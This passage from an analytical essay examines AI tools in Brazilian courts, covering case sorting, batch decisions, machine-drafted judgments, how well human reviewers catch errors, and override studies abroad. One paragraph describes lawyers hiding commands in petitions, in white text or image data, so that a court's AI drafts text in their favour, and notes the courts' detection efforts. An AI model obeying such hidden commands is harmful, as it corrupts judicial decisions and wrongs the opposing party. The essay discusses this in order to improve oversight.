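The researchers took the hours from an STF press notice of August 2018, which announced that Victor was running. They do not explain how the court measured them, and a court promoting a labour-saving tool had little reason to underestimate the hours it had been spending. Still, the total is plausible, since 23 people working 40 hours a week would reach it in 24 weeks. The intake has barely changed. With the same staff hours, the 41,084 cases of early 2025 would get 32 minutes each.

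Court officials have compared Victor's five seconds with several figures, two of which appear in *A (in)constitucionalidade da aplicação da inteligência artificial no processo decisório* (Mattar and Martins, 2020). Justice Cármen Lúcia said a staff member would need about three hours to convert a file's images into text. Justice Dias Toffoli said staff took between 40 minutes and an hour to recognise an appeal, a task Victor did with 85% success.

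Sorting a case cannot normally have taken three hours, because 42,000 cases would then have taken 126,000 hours. Even Toffoli's range implies at least 28,000 hours. The officials were probably describing different tasks. To find out how much time Victor saves, the court would have to compare the old 31 minutes with the time an analyst takes now, including the check. Coelho concludes that Victor has made the court significantly faster, but the court gave him no count of hours in its answers.

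### Why missed errors look like efficiency

Suppose a tool suggests themes for 1,000 appeals and gets 100 of them wrong. An analyst spends ten minutes checking each suggestion, catches all the errors and sorts those 100 appeals again from the start, at the old pace of 31 minutes each. Even with this thorough review, the average is about 13 minutes per appeal, less than half what it was before.

If the analyst cuts the check to two minutes, the office saves another 133 hours. If the shorter check misses all 100 errors, the office saves 52 more hours, because nobody redoes the work.

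### How much time the judges have

About 40.7 million new cases arrived in Brazil's courts in 2025 and the national backlog fell by about 4 million, so the courts must have closed about 45 million. That is about 2,400 for each of the 18,748 judges in the CNJ's count. Closed cases are only a rough measure of how many decisions judges make, because some cases end without much for a judge to read and others need several rulings.

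The table assumes that a judge works 200 eight-hour days a year and does nothing except decide cases. The STJ has 33 justices.

| Who | Cases | Hours available | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| STF staff sorting new cases, six months (2018 figure) | 42,000 | 22,000 in total | 31 |
| Average Brazilian judge, 2025 | 2,400 closed | 1,600 | 40 |
| Average STJ justice, 2025 | 23,700 decided | 1,600 | 4 |
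| STF president, first half of 2025 | 24,694 registered | 800 | 2 |

The judges' figures overstate the time available per case, because judges also hold hearings, sit in sessions and run their offices. If that work takes half the day, the minutes in the last three rows fall by half. The STF's president also runs the CNJ, and nobody in that position could compare every petition with its theme, however conscientious.

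The courts have far more staff time than judge time. Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the STF, said they had 18,000 judges and 280,000 staff, Brasil de Fato reported. If the staff also work 1,600 hours a year, they have about ten hours for every case closed. Much of that time goes to registries, security, computers and other work, but if only a tenth of it went to reading files, each case would get about an hour, which is more than the average judge could give it. So the courts may have enough people to read the ride-hailing driver's petition properly, but the person who signs the decision usually won't be the one who reads it.

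How staff use that time depends partly on what their managers count. Brazilian courts publish monthly tables of the decisions and orders each judge has issued, and a judge who spends an extra hour on a doubtful appeal looks slower in them. The Minas Gerais state court (TJMG) credits a library of ready-made AI instructions with cutting drafting time by up to 80%, but an office could use the saved hours either to read files or to issue more decisions.

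### Staff drafts and batches before AI

The older tables show that very high output predates AI. In September 2018, one judge on a federal appeals panel in Minas Gerais decided 1,401 appeals, according to TRF6's *Resumo dos Boletins Estatísticos das Atividades do Magistrado* (2018). Two colleagues decided 475 and 697. The month had 19 working days, which at eight hours a day left the first judge about six and a half minutes per appeal. The table covers only paper files, so software is an unlikely explanation.

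TRF6's August table shows that the same judge decided 268 appeals that month, or one every 41 minutes. Of the 1,401 in September, 1,146 were in a single column where the judge had none in August. That jump suggests that the panel decided a large group of similar appeals together, on paper and without AI. The office may also have prepared them over several months before the judge released them all at once. Monthly output alone doesn't show how carefully a batch was prepared.

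Staff were already doing much of the reading. In October 2018, the committee that manages precedents at the Minas Gerais court discussed how to find cases that raised the same question. According to its minutes (TJMG, 2018), the subject codes that the lower courts entered were not good enough for this. The committee decided to use a training course on formatting rulings to ask the judges' advisers to report repeated questions, so it evidently expected the advisers to know what was in the files.

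STF justices had also been voting without meeting for a decade before work on Victor began. In 2007 the court introduced its virtual plenary, where justices enter their votes online instead of debating in a room, according to a court official whose talk appears in Jornal Panorama Minas' *Debate avançou sobre limites e possibilidades do sistema de precedentes*.

The idea of deciding repetitive cases through one model decision is older than the software. In 2011 the vice-presidents of Brazil's state courts proposed that a single judge, drawn by lot, decide a repeated question while the other cases waited for the result. Vilela quotes the proposal with approval in *A racionalização procedimental como instrumento de melhoria da gestão judiciária*. He was then first vice-president of the Minas Gerais court and had helped redraft its internal rules with the same aim.

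This means that a judge signing an unread draft in 2026 is weak evidence against AI, because a judge in the same office might have done so in 2006, although none of this shows how often judges signed staff drafts without reading them. To blame the software, a critic would have to show that wrong matches became more common after the court adopted it, or that reviewers became worse at catching them.

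One plausible way software could have made things worse is that a clerk can use a search engine to assemble a group of appeals without opening a single file. With paper appeals, the clerk had to pick up each file and look at something inside it.

### How one decision becomes hundreds

Deciding cases in a batch takes four steps. Software or staff find cases that seem to raise the same question. Somebody checks that they belong together. A judge or the judge's adviser writes one model decision. The court's case system then copies the decision into every case in the group, and the judges approve the copies.

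Radar, the Minas Gerais court's tool, belongs to the first step. It grew out of Ágil, a simpler system that looks for unusual surges in new lawsuits. Ágil shows a district's normal filing rate, the size and dates of the increase, and the type of case behind it. But Ágil relies on the data on a case's cover, as Vilela explains, and the court wanted a tool that could also search the text inside.

Staats and Morais (2020), in *O programa RADAR como auxílio na resolução das demandas repetitivas*, describe how people use Radar. A user types words or phrases typical of a dispute, and the program returns the matching cases within milliseconds. When a judge opens a case in Themis, the court's case system, an alert shows whether it resembles other cases or a known theme. Staff had indexed 878 themes from the STJ, 671 from the STF and 38 of the court's own.

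Staats and Morais classify Radar as supervised machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, but the process they describe is closer to a search engine. A search engine has no fixed error rate because its results depend on the words the user picks. For example, a search for "driver", "platform" and "contract" would return the blocked-account case along with the employment claims.

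Radar had indexed 5,463,598 cases but only about 1.5 million documents. Even if every document came from a different case, nearly three-quarters of the cases had no searchable document. For those, the tool could compare little more than the cover data, which the court's committee had found inadequate for this purpose.

The STJ's Athos also finds similar cases, which can help the court spot recurring questions. To settle such a question, courts first choose two or more representative appeals. A wrongly included case does little harm if the court uses the search results only to choose these appeals, but it does more if an office later applies the ruling to every case on the list. It is unclear how often Athos groups cases wrongly.

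Elis, at the state court of Pernambuco, sorts tax-collection suits. Salomão and colleagues list it among the models in production in September 2022 but don't report its case volume or accuracy. Tax-collection suits are easier to decide in batches than most cases because the petitions are nearly identical and the differences that matter are often in specific data. A tax debt normally expires after five years, so two suits with the same wording can need opposite decisions because of one date. A reviewer can compare that date with the debt certificate in seconds, but can't check the driver's appeal as quickly because the difference there is in her argument.

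### The session of 7 November 2018

The Eighth Civil Chamber of the Minas Gerais court decided the best-known Brazilian batch on 7 November 2018. Mattar and Martins, citing the court's website, give the number of cases as 280. Vilela, whose account also comes from inside the court, confirms the date and the chamber but gives the number only as "some hundreds". He adds that the chamber judged them all in less than a second.

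The cases raised two questions that higher courts had already settled: whether public prosecutors can sue for medicine or treatment on behalf of identified patients (STJ Theme 766), and what legal effects temporary public employment has when it breaches the Constitution (STF Theme 916). Radar identified the cases, and Themis copied into each one a standardised vote applying the settled answers. Vilela describes finding the right precedent for a case as a future function of Radar, so a person presumably decided which theme applied.

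Five weeks earlier, the precedents committee had said that Radar would be able to sort cases by similarity once the court had digitised its files. The chamber may have used cases that were already electronic, or advisers may have helped to find them, in which case somebody had probably looked at the files.

We don't know what the judges had read before the session, and Vilela doesn't discuss it. Mattar and Martins write that the machine judged individual claims without close analysis of the files, but they infer this from how the system works and cite no evidence about how the judges prepared.

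The "less than a second" figure has probably hurt the court's reputation more than it should have. It measures how long the computer took to record the result. Recording would have been just as fast whether people had spent 23 hours checking the 280 cases, at five minutes each, or had checked none of them. The court could show whether anyone checked the cases if it had kept both the list that Radar first returned and the list that the chamber finally decided. Cases that people removed in between would be good evidence of a real check, although an unchanged list could mean that the search had worked well.

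### One careful reading, or none

Vilela defends batches both for speed and for equal treatment. He argues that people with the same claim should get the same answer, and that judges who don't have to repeat themselves can concentrate on unusual cases. He is right that reading the same legal argument 280 times is a poor use of a judge's attention, and a judge is unlikely to read the two-hundredth file well.

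Deciding cases in a batch can even improve the review. Suppose a chamber has 23 hours for 280 appeals. If it handles them separately, it has about five minutes per appeal for both the law and the facts. If it spends eight hours on a model decision for the whole group, it still has more than three minutes per appeal to check that each one belongs there. An error in the model decision is also easier to discover, because hundreds of lawyers will read it and many will have a reason to object.

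Mattar and Martins argue that batches of this kind are unconstitutional. They say the court has delegated judging to a machine, which cannot give reasons as the Constitution requires. This part of their argument is weak, because by their own description a judge of the court writes the standard vote, so the reasons that the software copies are the judge's.

Their other objection is much stronger. A court has to explain why it rejected the losing side's argument, and a standard vote can't answer an argument that only one appellant made. If a court put the driver's appeal in a batch under Theme 1291, the model decision would explain whether drivers are employees, but however well reasoned it was, it wouldn't address her blocked account.

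Strays like this are hard to avoid in a large group. Suppose each of 280 cases has a 99% chance of belonging, and that the mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that the whole group is correct is then

$$0.99^{280} \approx 0.06$$

or 6%. On average, about three cases would be in the wrong group. A spot check would probably not find them. If a reviewer read 20 of the 280 at random, there would be an 80% chance that the sample contained none of the three. Spot checks can expose a bad search that swept in dozens of unrelated cases, but they offer little protection to a single appellant.

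It makes sense to read the law once for the whole batch, but somebody still has to check that each case belongs in it. That check doesn't require reading the whole file. For temporary workers under Theme 916, the reviewer would have to confirm that the hiring was irregular, since the theme doesn't cover valid contracts. For Theme 1291, the reviewer could read the appellant's requests to see whether she wants the court to recognise her as an employee, and whether she wants anything else. The driver's request for a chance to defend herself would take her out of the batch.

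## When the machine drafts the decision: use, editing and errors that were signed

A reviewer can answer the single question of whether the driver's appeal belongs under Theme 1291 by reading what the appeal asks for. Brazilian courts now also use AI to write summaries, orders and whole judgments. These drafts give the reviewer much more to check, and the worst mistake may be an omission.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts a decision in the driver's case. The draft gives the dates she worked, cites two earlier rulings and explains why drivers are not employees. The reviewer can compare the dates with the file, look up the rulings and check that they support the point. Judging the reasoning takes legal knowledge. Each of these checks starts from a sentence in the draft. But if the draft omits the blocked account, the reviewer has no sentence to check, and because the text reads as smoothly as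 a complete one, only someone who knows the petition can notice the omission.

Small error rates add up in a draft as they do in a batch of cases. If a draft contains 50 checkable statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about a two in five chance that at least one is wrong. A reviewer who corrects a wrong date can't tell from that whether other mistakes remain.

### What the tools write

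Text generation was the most common kind of AI project that courts reported in late 2025. In the CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), 82 projects produce content such as summaries and drafts, 57 classify or predict, and 17 do both. (The categories must overlap, because with 13 projects of other kinds they add up to more than the 157 in the survey.)

The STF launched its drafting tool, MARIA, in December 2024, after recruiting companies through a public call to help build it, Itabira Online reported. MARIA drafts the official summaries of justices' votes, the reports that open decisions on appeals, and a first analysis of *reclamações*, the driver's last resort against a misapplied thesis. If she filed one, MARIA's analysis might be the first account of her case that anyone in the justice's office read. Staff and the justice can then edit MARIA's drafts. The CNJ's duty to log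 such use does not bind the STF, so an outsider would have to ask whether the court keeps the original versions.

The report is the part of a decision that sets out the facts and each side's arguments. A machine-drafted report can influence the decision even though it contains no ruling. A judge with little time may rely on it to learn what the case is about, and an argument missing from it is unlikely to be answered in the reasoning. This illustrates the criticism in *Towards Responsible AI Governance in the Brazilian Judiciary* (Fonseca, 2025) that the CNJ's risk classes underestimate how much auxiliary services influence decisions.

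At the STJ, a tool called Logos drafts reports and decisions. Most of what the court has published about its use in 2026 concerns training. The minutes of an August committee meeting, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (STJ, 2026), record that the court completed 32 Logos classes for justices' offices in May and June. The committee also wanted offices to share good practice and asked for proposals to extend the tool to administrative work. In November the court was preparing to train the justices themselves, according to *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (Bonin, 2026).

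That order suggests staff do much of the prompting and first editing. A justice may therefore receive a text that staff have already revised, without knowing which parts came from Logos. The STJ's minutes for May 2026 mention a plan to collect users' suggestions for improving the tool. The court could use the same exercise to ask how often staff discard a draft or find an argument missing from it. Neither set of minutes gives the number of drafts or the share that anyone changed.

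Other courts have their own assistants, such as Galileu at the labour court TRT4 and ASSIS at the state court of Rio de Janeiro. The head of the AI committee at the Minas Gerais state court told Galf what the court's assistant records, but he did not mention the draft. If the draft isn't recorded, an auditor can't see what the judge did with it.

Many judges use commercial chatbots instead. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes judges who pay for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini themselves and use them to summarise files, transcribe hearings, compare witness statements and find case law. Ferrari is a federal judge who helped write Resolution 615. In May 2026 the STJ was still drafting its own rules for outside tools.

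### Deciding before or after reading the draft

The judges Galf interviewed in 2026 review drafts in quite different ways. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a state judge in São Paulo, reads and decides the case before he asks Claude for a draft based on one of his earlier texts. He then revises the draft. He refuses to discuss the merits with Claude beforehand because he thinks doing so would bias him.

Madeira Dezem's method makes review easier because he compares the draft with a decision he has already reached, which gives him some chance of noticing what the draft leaves out. A judge who starts from the draft has to form an independent view while reading a persuasive argument for one side. But Madeira Dezem's method saves less time, because he still reads the case.

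Roberto Corcioli, another São Paulo judge, took a post in a busy civil court expecting to rely on AI. His whole team uses Gemini with a shared set of instructions. He has refined these to include the points to examine in different types of case and the positions he usually takes. In complex cases he does an initial analysis and then guides Gemini. In repetitive cases he sometimes enters only the general instructions, and he and his team check the result against the file. He told Galf that this is no "blind delegation" and that he constantly tells his staff to check everything.

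Ferrari and colleagues read Resolution 615 as barring judges from asking generative AI what the outcome should be. Madeira Dezem's practice clearly complies. It is less clear whether Corcioli's handling of repetitive cases does, because the AI writes a draft first, but it applies positions that he wrote into the instructions, much as a human assistant would. The main danger is a case that looks repetitive but isn't. The team could easily apply the standard instructions for employment claims to the driver's petition, and whether anyone noticed the blocked account would depend on how they checked the file.

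Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, encourages her staff to avoid AI and asks them to tell her when and why they use it. When people write without AI, she explained, she knows each person's weaknesses and what needs her attention, but AI text can look good even when its content is invented.

Her point matters because experienced reviewers read some things more closely than others. A judge may know that one assistant is careless with dates and another overlooks procedural objections, and check their drafts for those mistakes. If both start using a chatbot, their drafts may be equally polished and contain mistakes that neither would have made alone. A judge who doesn't know about the change will keep looking for the old mistakes instead of the new ones.

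An assistant in a state trial court told Galf anonymously that a colleague's use of AI had sharply increased his or her output but also introduced errors, and that their superior was not reviewing the work closely. Nobody can check this account, and the judges who gave their names had reason to present their habits favourably. A handful of interviews can show that both careful and careless review exist, but not which is more common.

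Fonseca's research may eventually give a fuller picture. He planned in-depth interviews with judges, court administrators and senior officials at the CNJ and elsewhere, and his case studies include Victor and the STJ's Athos. In October 2025 he described the interviews as the next phase, and the results still seem to be pending. The interviews would be most useful if he asked people to show how they checked a recent draft, since nearly everyone will say they review the output.

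### What judges and staff told the CNJ

The largest published survey of individual users, analysed in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024), is already old. The CNJ emailed it to all active judges and court staff in May 2024, and 1,681 judges (9.1%) and 16,844 staff (6.0%) replied over the next month.

About half of each group, 49.4% of judges and 49.5% of staff, had used generative AI for text at least once. These figures include private and academic use, so they don't measure use for court work alone. Most users used it only rarely or occasionally. They mostly used tools openly available on the internet, and very few used one that their court provided.

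The respondents resembled the whole workforce in age and gender, but that doesn't rule out selection bias, contrary to what Maranhão argues. People curious about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, whatever their age. The judges who replied and had used AI make up only 4.5% of all Brazilian judges. If every judge who didn't reply had also used it, the share would be 95%. The true share was surely well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it much.

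Fear, on the other hand, could have lowered the figures, because some people who used AI for judgments may not have said so or may not have replied. The form asked for the respondent's court, position, year of birth and year of appointment, which would be enough to identify many people in a small court. Respondents also listed doubts about whether using AI was lawful and ethical among their main difficulties.

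Most respondents did not tell colleagues or superiors about their use of AI, which is the most relevant finding for human review. Maranhão considers this worrying because it hampers internal review. He is more optimistic about the many users who complained of inaccurate output, because he thinks people who are aware of errors tend to check the text. That is plausible, but people often trust a tool's answers even when they know it makes mistakes, and the questionnaire did not measure how much users corrected.

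Use has grown since then. By July 2026, AI had reached 94% of the judiciary, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies (Camargo, 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*). These figures measure how widely institutions have adopted AI, not how many judgments it drafts. In December, Motta reported CNJ data showing that judges' own use had risen steeply. Few judges systematically disclose this use, so a losing party usually can't tell whether AI wrote the first draft of the decision.

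For catching errors before anyone signs, discussing AI use within the judge's office matters more than disclosing it to the parties. The guidance for judges in New Zealand, which Maranhão summarises, stresses this internal discussion but does not require judges to disclose AI use in their decisions. Disclosure to the driver's lawyer would help afterwards, by giving her a reason to check the citations and look for missing arguments.

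### Errors that reached a signed decision

In the first known Brazilian case, which came to light in 2023, a federal judge in Acre signed a decision that relied on STJ precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The losing lawyer noticed and reported it to the inspectorate of TRF1, the federal regional court responsible for Acre (Neri, 2023, *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT*). The inspectorate's head told judges about the incident in *Circular Coger 33* (2023), signed on 31 October, which refers readers to an explanation of AI "hallucinations", the invented facts and sources that such tools can produce.

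Two weeks later the CNJ confirmed that it was investigating and had summoned the judge to explain the errors. Officials called it the first case of its kind in the country, according to LatestLaws' *Federal Judge under lens for AI errors in ruling* (2023). It is unclear how the investigation ended.

The council also considered a request to stop judges using ChatGPT. In a June 2024 ruling, the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* (2024), it found that the request identified no specific administrative act to review and noted that a working group was already studying the subject. Maranhão reports that the council stressed the need for human supervision at every stage of a case. Eight months later the council approved Resolution 615, which permits AI drafts.

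The anonymous assistant from the trial court told Galf in 2026 about another error he had come across, a judgment that named witnesses who had never been part of the case. The court corrected it after a party objected. The assistant did not identify the court, and Galf mentions no disciplinary proceedings.

In September 2026 a court in Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions someone had given to an AI, as reported in O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026). It is unclear who first noticed, how the court explained it, or whether the CNJ took action.

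These errors are evidence of different failures. Leftover instructions are so conspicuous that probably nobody read that part of the final text attentively, although the legal content may have been sound. The invented witnesses would have looked normal to someone who read only the judgment, but a reviewer who knew the file should have noticed them, which suggests that the draft was checked only for style, if at all. A judge who knows the file well and reads every word can still miss an invented precedent, because the only way to discover it is to look it up.

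Some lawyers are now trying to manipulate the drafts by hiding commands in petitions, for example in white letters on a white page or in the data attached to an image, so that a court's AI will produce text in their favour. Even reading the whole petition may not help, because a person can't see the command. Galf reports that the CNJ approved a protocol in June 2026 that calls for technical safeguards as well as attentive supervision. By August the STJ was using its new AI computers to look for such commands. A reviewer who knows the case may still notice that a draft is oddly one-sided, but software is better placed to find the hidden text.

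### Why the known cases give no error rate

The cases disprove any claim that human review always works. They don't show how often it fails, because the number of known cases depends on four quantities that nobody has published:

$$\text{known cases} = N \times e \times (1-c) \times d$$

As before, *e* is the machine's error rate and *c* is the catch rate, but *e* now counts only serious errors. *N* is the number of AI drafts that people reviewed, and *d* is the share of signed errors that later became public.

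Suppose courts review a million drafts and 50,000 of them (5%) contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 99% of these errors, 500 reach a signed decision, and if one in 50 of those becomes public, the public learns of ten cases. If reviewers catch only half, 25,000 errors reach a signed decision, but the public still learns of only ten cases if one in 2,500 becomes public.

The errors that become public are also unusual. A lawyer can search for a precedent and find that it doesn't exist, and anyone can recognise an instruction to a chatbot. Such errors are easy to report because nobody can defend the text. If a draft leaves out the driver's main argument, the result looks like an ordinary bad judgment. Her lawyer may appeal, but neither of them is likely to learn that a machine caused the omission, and no journalist will count it as an AI error.

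In both cases where it is known who noticed the error, it was someone on one side of the dispute. The parties thus act as a second line of review, which works best for people with an attentive lawyer and a reason to contest the result. These cases don't show that parties catch more errors than judges do, because the sample includes only errors that judges signed. When a judge deletes an invented precedent before signing, there is usually no public record.

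An increase in known cases would be hard to interpret too. Judges use AI much more than in 2023, and lawyers and journalists now know what to look for. Both changes would bring more errors to light even if review had improved. To estimate the error rate, a court would have to have someone check a random sample of signed decisions with AI drafts against the case files.

### Does responsibility make judges check?

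The courts usually reply that the judge remains responsible. Itabira Online reported that when the CNJ approved Resolution 615, Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the councillor who had supervised the text, promised that "nobody will be judged by a robot".

The judge's responsibility matters because a judge can't answer a complaint about an invented precedent by blaming the software. It also gives judges a reason to organise their offices well, as Corcioli and Rodrigues try to do in opposite ways. But it makes judges check more carefully only if they expect carelessness to have consequences.

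If a judge signs 2,000 AI drafts a year without opening the files, and 1% of the decisions contain a serious error, that makes 20 such errors a year. If one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an investigation, the judge has about a 2% chance of facing one in a given year. Spending half an hour on each file would take 1,000 hours a year. These numbers are invented but not absurd, and they imply that a judge who cares only about staying out of trouble is better off signing without reading.

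Most judges presumably also care about deciding correctly and about their reputations, and a public scandal might frighten the whole profession. But fear of embarrassment would probably improve some checks more than others. After the case in Acre, a sensible judge would look up every citation, which takes minutes and prevents the mistake most likely to reach the newspapers. Judges have much less to fear from an omitted argument, so fear of exposure does little to protect the driver, whose problem is the missing page about her account.

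The threat of punishment can also make review worse. An assistant who fears punishment for using ChatGPT may not mention it, and the judge then reads the draft as the assistant's own work. Maranhão suggested that courts offer official tools to encourage openness. That may help, but in Minas Gerais the unreported use of ChatGPT continued after the court launched its own AI assistant.

There is little evidence from Brazil on how these effects balance out. Fonseca points out that the CNJ's framework lacks clear sanctions and graduated responses to breaches, so judges have not faced a consistent system of penalties. If inspectorates want responsibility to affect ordinary drafts, they could check a few randomly chosen signed decisions from each office every year, along with their case files. A judge who signed 2,000 decisions a year, with serious errors in 1% of them, would still have only about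 a 5% chance of being caught by five random checks. That is more than double the risk in the earlier example, and unlike complaints from lawyers, the checks would cover omissions as well as invented citations.

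## What experiments and override figures from other countries show

Researchers can learn how often reviewers miss errors by giving people wrong advice on purpose and counting how many follow it. No Brazilian court seems to have published such an experiment, but researchers in Spain have run two in which volunteers judged defendants with the help of a faulty machine.

### Wrong advice about guilt

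In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to read witness statements and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty. They also showed participants a rating from an AI system, which they had invented so that they could decide when it would be wrong.

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain. Each judged a homicide, a threat and a trespass, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Each case had seven statements that all pointed the same way, two of them less clearly than the rest. The AI's rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Nobody told the participants how reliable the AI was. Seventy-six participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other 74 gave their own judgment before they saw the rating.

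In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged the defendant correctly, against 37% of those who had. (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.29.)

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong rating. But of the 125 who changed it, 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. The catch rate was therefore 83%, but only 39% of participants chose the right rating. The court equivalent would be an analyst who senses that Theme 1291 doesn't suit the driver's appeal and switches to a neighbouring theme that doesn't suit it either.

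Judging first did not protect the final answer. Among the people who had judged first, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43% once they saw the wrong rating. In the other group it was 34% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. An analyst could likewise read the driver's petition, correctly conclude that it concerns a blocked account, and then lose confidence on seeing "Theme 1291". An independent first reading is most useful if the system stores it and somebody else looks into any disagreement with the AI, which is roughly what Agudo and colleagues propose.

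The second experiment, whose plan the researchers registered in advance, had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly Mexicans and Spaniards. Each estimated the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100, in nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, so the right answer was obvious. When the statements pointed to innocence, the average estimate was 28 among people who had already seen the wrong rating and 18 among those who had not. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80, respectively. Each gap is about half a standard deviation. People who had seen the wrong rating made weaker judgments, but on average still leaned the right way.

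When participants could see the AI's rating, about 30% of each group corrected all three wrong ratings. That figure can still mean that participants corrected most errors, because someone with a two-in-three chance of correcting each error would correct all three only about 30% of the time.

Correct advice helped in the first experiment, where 63% of those who saw it before judging got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. In the second experiment, this benefit was not statistically significant. If it is real, requiring court analysts to decide before they see a suggestion may prevent some correct decisions as well as some errors.

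The participants were laypeople recruited online, and no one's freedom depended on their answers, so professionals might do better. But the errors were much easier to spot than a single page about a blocked account, and the participants had only a few cases to judge.

### Trials in working courts

Studies with real judges and court staff have mostly measured how much work they get through. In the largest, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group of 1,197 received an AI assistant and training in how to use it for judicial work, 180 received the assistant with only a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. The assistant is called JudgeGPT, which is also the name of the paper by Ferrari and colleagues. It combined an OpenAI model with a library of about 129,000 Pakistani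 rulings and statutes.

Districts where more judges had received the assistant and the specific training closed more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise. The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of pairs from the trained judges and 42% of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their judgments matched the model's 71% of the time and each other's 73% of the time.

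These results are good news about productivity and make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't show that judges caught the assistant's mistakes. Many errors never lead to an appeal, and the appeal figures cover only about nine months, which is too short to show how many decisions the higher courts will reverse. The comparison of opinions also wouldn't reveal an argument that the judge left out.

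In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they delegated something substantive, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little input of their own. The specific training moved judges away from open legal questions and towards polishing and summarising text, which Mehmood and colleagues consider safer because the assistant is less likely to invent law. They are probably right about invented precedents. But a summary could omit the driver's blocked account, and a judge who has learned that summaries are the safe use may check them less.

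The closest Brazilian study, *IA e Produtividade Judicial* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026), evaluated MIDAS at the state court of Ceará between June and August 2025. MIDAS is software that groups judges' decisions by similarity of text, so that court staff can prepare the documents that carry them out, such as a summons to a defendant, in batches. The 37 staff who used it produced about 10 more documents a day than 25 colleagues who worked case by case, an increase of 37%. The average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12.

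The researchers randomised the decisions but not the staff, and about 90% of the urgent decisions went to the group without MIDAS. The gain hardly changed when they adjusted for urgency and type of decision, so MIDAS probably did save time. They could not measure whether the documents were correct.

Pierri and colleagues argue that a bad grouping costs efficiency but does not directly affect anyone's rights, because the staff member stays in control. That holds only if the staff member notices the error. With MIDAS, a person analyses the group once and then fills in the names, amounts and addresses for each case, so a decision that doesn't belong may get only a glance. On 24 occasions someone using the tool produced more than 100 documents in a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each, while their colleagues did so twice. Some of these documents matter to their recipients, since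 a summons starts the time limit for a defence.

The court now plans a statewide randomised trial that will also include a tool to help judges draft decisions. If the researchers check a sample of the output against the files, Brazil could get its first measured figures on errors that reviewers missed.

### Override rates in prisons and bail courts

Some governments that use risk scores have counted how often officials depart from them. In Catalonia, the RisCanvi tool rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or modifies the rating. Another person must validate any change. Agudo and colleagues cite a figure from Saura and Aragó that officials disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, but they do not give the period it covers.

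Comparing that rate with another figure they cite doesn't show how many errors officials catch. According to a report published in 2015, only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The ratings of the other 82% weren't necessarily wrong, because a high-risk rating expresses a probability and the prison may have acted on the warning. Also, the 3.2% is the share of all ratings that officials changed, including the low ones.

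American bail judges override their tools far more often. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions, often using a score that predicts missed hearings or new arrests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, including the first randomised field trial of such a tool with judges, which tested the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, an override rate of about 30%.

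Judges working alone would often have reached the same result as the tool, so a 70% rate of agreement doesn't mean that it changed 70% of decisions. The trial's control group shows that the tool mattered very little, since error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between judges who saw its recommendations and judges who did not. With 1,891 cases, however, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points, assuming groups of equal size. One analysis also found that the tool's recommendations were needlessly harsh and more often wrong than judges' unaided decisions. A judge in that court who often ignored the tool may therefore have been doing the job well.

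Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found nearly the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there also overrode the algorithm frequently, but when they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm would have. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

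Such a study is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers used the outcomes of defendants whom only the lenient judges released to help estimate what jailed defendants would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse simply for releasing more people.

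The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to have come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

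| Setting | What people could override | How often they did | What is known about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan prisons, RisCanvi | All risk ratings | 3.2% | Nothing about whether the changes were right |
| US trial of the Public Safety Assessment | All bail recommendations | About 30% | No significant difference from judges who saw no recommendation |
| US mid-Atlantic city | All bail recommendations | Frequently | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it |
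| First Spanish experiment | Wrong ratings only | 83% | 39% of participants chose the right rating |

Ranking the judges in the mid-Atlantic city by override rate would not have separated the best from the worst. This is another reason not to give Brazilian analysts a target for how often they disagree with the AI, though a rate as low as Catalonia's is still worth investigating.

### What makes people agree more or less

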